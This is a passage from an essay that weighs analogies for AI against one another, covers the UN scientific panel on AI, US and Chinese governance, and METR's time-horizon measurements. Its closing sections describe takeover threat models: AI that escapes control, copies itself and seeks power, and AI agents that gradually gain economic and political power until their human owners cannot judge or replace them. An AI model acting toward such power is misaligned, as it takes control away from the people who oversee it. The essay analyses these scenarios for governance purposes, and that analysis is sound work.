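Public discussion of AI may already be changing in that direction. Wakefield argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares a graph of AI progress from the evaluator METR with the carbon dioxide graph that Al Gore made famous. He finds METR's scarier because it goes off the chart in 5 years rather than 50. This supports Kohler's point about speed. But carbon dioxide warms the planet by a known mechanism, while METR's graph shows the length of the tasks AI can complete, and it takes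 a further argument to show that this ability could lead to catastrophe.

### The UN's panel on AI and the IPCC

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is close to the "IPCC for AI" that people had asked for. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), it assesses existing research and informs policy without prescribing it. Its terms of reference otherwise differ a good deal from the IPCC's.

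| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Member governments, with hundreds of scientists as authors | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity |
| How often it reports | Major assessments every five to seven years | A summary report every year |
| Role of governments | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line | They appoint the experts but do not approve the text line by line |

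A yearly report suits a technology that changes as fast as Kohler describes, but governments can disown its findings more easily because they have not agreed to every sentence. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues argue in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that the climate panel's decisions about using AI to find and assess research are partly political, because the panel has a social function as well as a technical one. A faster procedure could produce an equally accurate report and still perform that social function badly.

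The AI panel also has a problem getting evidence, which follows from Kohler's distinction between public and private science. The IPCC can draw on a large published literature and public measurements, whereas much of the evidence about the most advanced AI is inside a few companies. The panel's mandate also covers only non-military uses, so it leaves out much of the rivalry that leads people to make the nuclear comparison.

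### How the two powers discuss catastrophe

The American government uses the nuclear comparison to present AI as a race. The Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear stockpile, declared on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*. An Angry Planet episode with Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons expert at the Carnegie Endowment, discusses whether AI instead needs its own IAEA or non-proliferation treaty. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

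Some American legislators want to stop the race. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Superintelligence usually means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

In China, a national standards committee on cybersecurity published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024. Its list of risks includes AI that people can no longer control, which might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power over humans.

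Neither document is binding yet. The Chinese framework is only guidance, and the American bill comes from two members of Congress while the Department of Energy talks about winning. A national ban would not solve the verification problem either, because each government would still have to convince the other that it was obeying its own law.

The next international summit on AI governance, the fifth, will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities for the summit: using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, as its delegate for the summit.

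## Electricity, industry, brains and aliens: the long-run transition to machines

Governments negotiating over AI need some idea of how quickly it will change their economies and whether people will still be running them afterwards. Kohler's other five comparisons bear on both questions. He compares AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution as an economic change, and to the brain, the neocortex and aliens as a mind.

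### Electricity

Kohler dates the electrification of the United States to roughly 1880 to 1950. People who compare electrification with AI, especially Andrew Ng, see both as general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and change how it works. Such technologies become more useful as people invent things to go with them. Electric motors, for instance, did more for factories once owners rearranged their buildings and machines to suit the motors.

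Kohler also compares how companies buy electricity and AI. Factories at first generated most of their own power, but after 1900 they increasingly bought it from central stations, which were cheaper. Cloud providers already rent out AI hardware, and Kohler thinks companies may employ fewer people for intellectual work and hire "AI remote workers" as needed.

That would put people out of work, and he thinks the comparison with electricity fails on this point. He writes that electrification replaced one artificial source of power with another and never caused significant worry about mass job losses. This is a little too strong, since John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, while electrification was still under way. But Keynes meant new technology in general, and Kohler is probably right that the First Industrial Revolution is a better guide to unrest over jobs.

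Some of the other differences suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity did. Electrification required new lines to every home, whereas AI uses existing data networks. Electricity has no world market because power lines lose energy over distance, while a data centre can serve customers on another continent. But Kohler's entry on aliens describes the AI boom as a rapid build-out of infrastructure, including data centres and power grids. Because AI suppliers need this new infrastructure, a shortage of power could still slow AI down.

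Governments regulate electricity grids as natural monopolies with duties to the public, and Kohler finds no equivalent for AI. One would be hard to design because AI models, unlike electricity, are not uniform. It is reasonable to ask a second AI doctor for a diagnosis, whereas powering a medical device from a different plant would not change its result. A regulator can set a standard voltage, but to set a similar standard for AI it would have to judge the quality of answers.

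*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) presents AI partly as a continuation of fifty years of change in computing, from personal computers to the internet and mobile phones. Kohler does not include computing among his comparisons, but it is a closer precedent than electricity because AI reaches people through devices they already own.

### The Industrial Revolution

Kohler distinguishes four things people mean when they say that AI will bring another Industrial Revolution: a jump in industrial productivity, a shift of most workers into a different sector, faster growth of the whole economy, and machines replacing human brain power as steam engines replaced muscle power. One could happen without the others. For example, workers could move to new sectors while the economy grows at its usual rate.

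Kohler is most interested in who gained from industrialization. For about the first fifty years, he writes, only the owners of capital benefited, while workers' real wages stagnated or fell. Economic historians call this "Engels' pause" and still debate how flat wages were. Kohler attributes it to workers' weaker bargaining power, because machines let employers replace skilled workers with less skilled ones, who were themselves easier to replace. AI could do the same to office workers. A fifty-year pause would outlast most careers, so an eventual recovery in wages would be little comfort to those workers.

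Both revolutions also changed how people invent things. In the first, organised research gradually took over from lone inventors. Kohler sees AI as a new method of invention, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials. He thinks AI could later automate science.

Kohler expects less political instability this time because populations are older, with fewer young people willing to take risks. An ageing society may even welcome automation where it is short of workers. The Industrial Revolution made energy abundant, whereas he expects AI to make intelligence abundant and leave energy relatively scarce.

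The economist Anton Korinek takes the point about scarcity further in *The economics of transformative AI*. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the main limit on output. Kohler gives a small example of how such limits ease. British farms were short of nitrogen until farmers added clover to their crop rotation, which helped to feed a growing urban workforce. Once machines could multiply, labour became the bottleneck and wages rose. Korinek argues that if AI makes labour reproducible too, people will no longer be the bottleneck. He thinks wages will probably rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse suddenly.

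A simple case shows why the fall could be sudden. If software does nine of the ten steps in a job, the person who does the tenth can complete far more jobs in a day and may earn more. If software learns the tenth step and can do the whole job for 5 francs an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that. So rising wages in the first stage would be poor evidence about wages in the second. Korinek also rejects the idea that technology must always create new jobs, and says it did so while people were the bottleneck.

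### The pace of change and METR's measurements

Kohler expects machines to take over brain work much faster than they took over muscle work. He gives no date, but his entry on the brain includes some growth rates. The computing power that goes into large AI models grows about 4.2-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months, and their number of parameters grows about 2.8-fold a year, doubling roughly every eight months. Human ancestors' brains took about 1.8 million years to double in volume.

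These figures describe the size of the machines and not what they can do. METR, the evaluator whose graph alarmed Bregman, measures ability instead. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. One way to write this is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, P is one half. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that the model works for 27 hours, and it may finish much sooner.

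A model that succeeds only half the time is too unreliable for many jobs. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours. But foxphilip shows in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the horizon also grows exponentially when the threshold is 80 per cent.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had described growth this fast and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not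 slowed by November.

Even people close to the measurements guessed too low. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the older trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. A researcher who has since joined METR guessed 24 hours, and a month later wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

The finding strongly supports Kohler's view of how fast AI is improving. It gives less support to his view of how fast the economy will change, because his dates for electricity, 1880 to 1950, cover its adoption, and METR does not measure adoption. Public models would reach tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in autumn 2028 at the current rate, or in mid-2030 at the older rate. Companies might still need years after that to reorganise around such models.

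The measurements also cover only some kinds of work. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, although METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Long tasks are expensive to test as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as the models improved.

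### The brain

The comparison with the brain goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a simple logical device. In the modern version, an artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and weights of 1, it responds only when both inputs are on if the threshold is 2, and when at least one is on if the threshold is 1. Positive weights excite the neuron and negative ones inhibit it, much as different chemicals do in the brain.

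Intelligence increases with scale in both brains and AI models, and this is the important similarity for long-run predictions. Species with larger brains for their body size tend to be more intelligent, and AI models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. If that continues, there is no obvious reason for AI to stop at the human level. But the brain does not learn by backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's weights by tracing its errors backwards, so the two may not improve in the same way.

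According to Kohler's figures, neurons usually fire at most about 250 times a second, while chips carry out billions of steps. Signals between neurons travel at up to 120 metres a second, while signals in a chip can't exceed the speed of light, which is 2.5 million times faster. However, a model does not think 2.5 million times faster than a person, because the brain has billions of neurons working at once.

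Kohler also points out that developers can see every connection in a model. He wrote in 2024 that scientists had fully mapped only one biological network, that of a roundworm, but Michael Winding and colleagues had mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva in 2023. His point still holds for human brains, which no one has fully mapped. Developers can also edit a model's connections, which ought to help people stay in control, but they understand only a little of what the connections do.

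### The neocortex

Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compare AI to the neocortex. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the brain researcher describes the neocortex as a sheet of neural tissue that makes up about 75 per cent of the human brain and repeats much the same circuit throughout. The neocortex does much of the planning, and the limbic system, a group of deeper structures, is involved in emotion and motivation.

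According to organism.earth's *Elon Musk*, Musk said in 2018 that the cortex mostly works to make the limbic system happy. If so, a simple part of the brain directs a much more powerful one, and people might direct a more powerful AI in the same way. Kohler calls this added layer an exocortex. He draws the modest lesson that personal AI should serve its user's goals, which he says does not require a brain implant.

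He thinks the brain offers no clear example of a weak master with a strong servant, because the anatomy behind the comparison is wrong. The comparison comes from Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, in which evolution added new layers on top of a reptilian brain. But all vertebrates share similar brain parts, which have evolved into different sizes and arrangements. Planning and motivation depend on several regions working together, and the front of the cortex helps set goals as well as pursue them.

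Even if the anatomy in the brain analogy were correct, it would not show whether people could control AI. A neocortex cannot survive outside its body, so it lives or dies with the limbic system, whereas Kohler expects large AI models to become increasingly autonomous. An exocortex might also serve the company that owns its hardware rather than its user when their goals conflict.

Unlike a human brain, a machine does not have to fit inside a skull. Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016) had already noted that a human brain must fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, while a machine has neither limit. The essay also used the word "Machinocene" years before Kohler's newsletter did.

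### Aliens

The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the alien comparison as a warning, saying that the threat is coming from California "instead of coming from outer space" (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). Chatbots get their friendly, human manner from training on people's ratings of their answers, and the comparison also suggests that this manner may hide a very different way of reasoning.

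Kohler argues that aliens who develop technology would probably be either far behind humans or far ahead. If another civilisation developed technology at a random moment within a million years of ours, before or after, the chance that it did so within a thousand years of us would be one in a thousand. He also thinks advanced aliens would probably be digital, since digital beings travel through space more easily, and would want power and data centres rather than the air and farmland that humans want.

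The argument about timing does not apply well to AI, because AI starts from human writing and from designs that people improve step by step, whereas two civilisations start independently. Kohler lists AI's more gradual development as a difference. People may therefore have a period when AI is roughly at their own level and they can test and change it, though this period could be short, judging by METR's figures.

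He also thinks governments would probably try to keep a first meeting with aliens under central control, whereas millions of people already talk to AI every day. This makes AI more familiar and harder to contain.

Kohler adds a story about what a weaker society can expect from a stronger one. Some Melanesian islanders began to worship the US Air Force after its planes dropped supplies in the Second World War. The Air Force never returned to them, but it has dropped supplies on islands in Micronesia, where nobody worships it, every Christmas since 1952.

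### Whether people remain in charge

Taken at face value, the comparisons suggest different answers about who will be in charge. Kohler's lists of differences complicate every one of them.

| Comparison | Who would be in charge if it held | A difference Kohler lists |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | People, using a tool with no goals | AI systems increasingly act on their own |
| Industrial Revolution | People, with owners ahead of workers | AI agents could take control of the economy |
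| Brain | Unclear, though larger networks would be more intelligent | Developers can read and edit a model's connections |
| Neocortex | People, with AI carrying out their wishes | AI may not depend on its user |
| Aliens | Whichever side is more advanced | People make AI and have some control over it |

Kohler's own account of a machine-dominated economy combines the two groups. The change is gradual, like an economic one, but the machines end up with the power that people usually associate with aliens. In his entry on the Industrial Revolution, he suggests that AI agents could gain economic and political power by legal and financial means, without a war, until they vastly outnumber and outperform people. AI depends on people at first, but this dependence later reverses.

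His earlier work suggests how that could come about. A company might let an AI agent handle its purchasing because the agent is cheaper, and its competitors would then have to do the same. After some years, the staff could no longer do the job themselves, like the grid operators in his 2020 paper with Scharte. Each company would still have human owners, who might be very rich but would have little control if they could not judge or replace the agents' decisions.

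Korinek similarly argues from economics that an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". Both arguments show that such an economy is possible, but not that governments would allow it. A government could, for example, bar AI agents from owning property or require a person to approve large contracts. These rules would cost money, so competition between countries would put pressure on governments to relax them.

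Kohler does not say which political system would follow. The possibilities he names include a universal basic income, authoritarian rule through technology, a single AI-led world power, capitalism without humans, and a "snow crash", named after Neal Stephenson's novel, in which companies have taken over much of what states do.

His newsletter has since moved closer to these political questions. On Reletter's *Machinocene* page, he describes it as a blog about "exploring and preparing for a future filled with AGIs", especially by adapting public policy and international institutions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to the same page, he has worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance since 2024.

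In "How to create a country if you're an AI", Kohler asks whether the most powerful country of the 22nd century might not exist yet. He observes that discussions of AGI and geopolitics usually focus on the United States and China, and on which human political organisations will gain or lose power. "Greenland as the Osage Nation of the Singularity" opens with the Osage, a Native American people whose homeland passed from nominal French sovereignty to American control in the Louisiana Purchase. "Don't Wait for AGI Day" begins with a workshop he led for 20 members of an international organisation that works to reduce harm from armed conflict.
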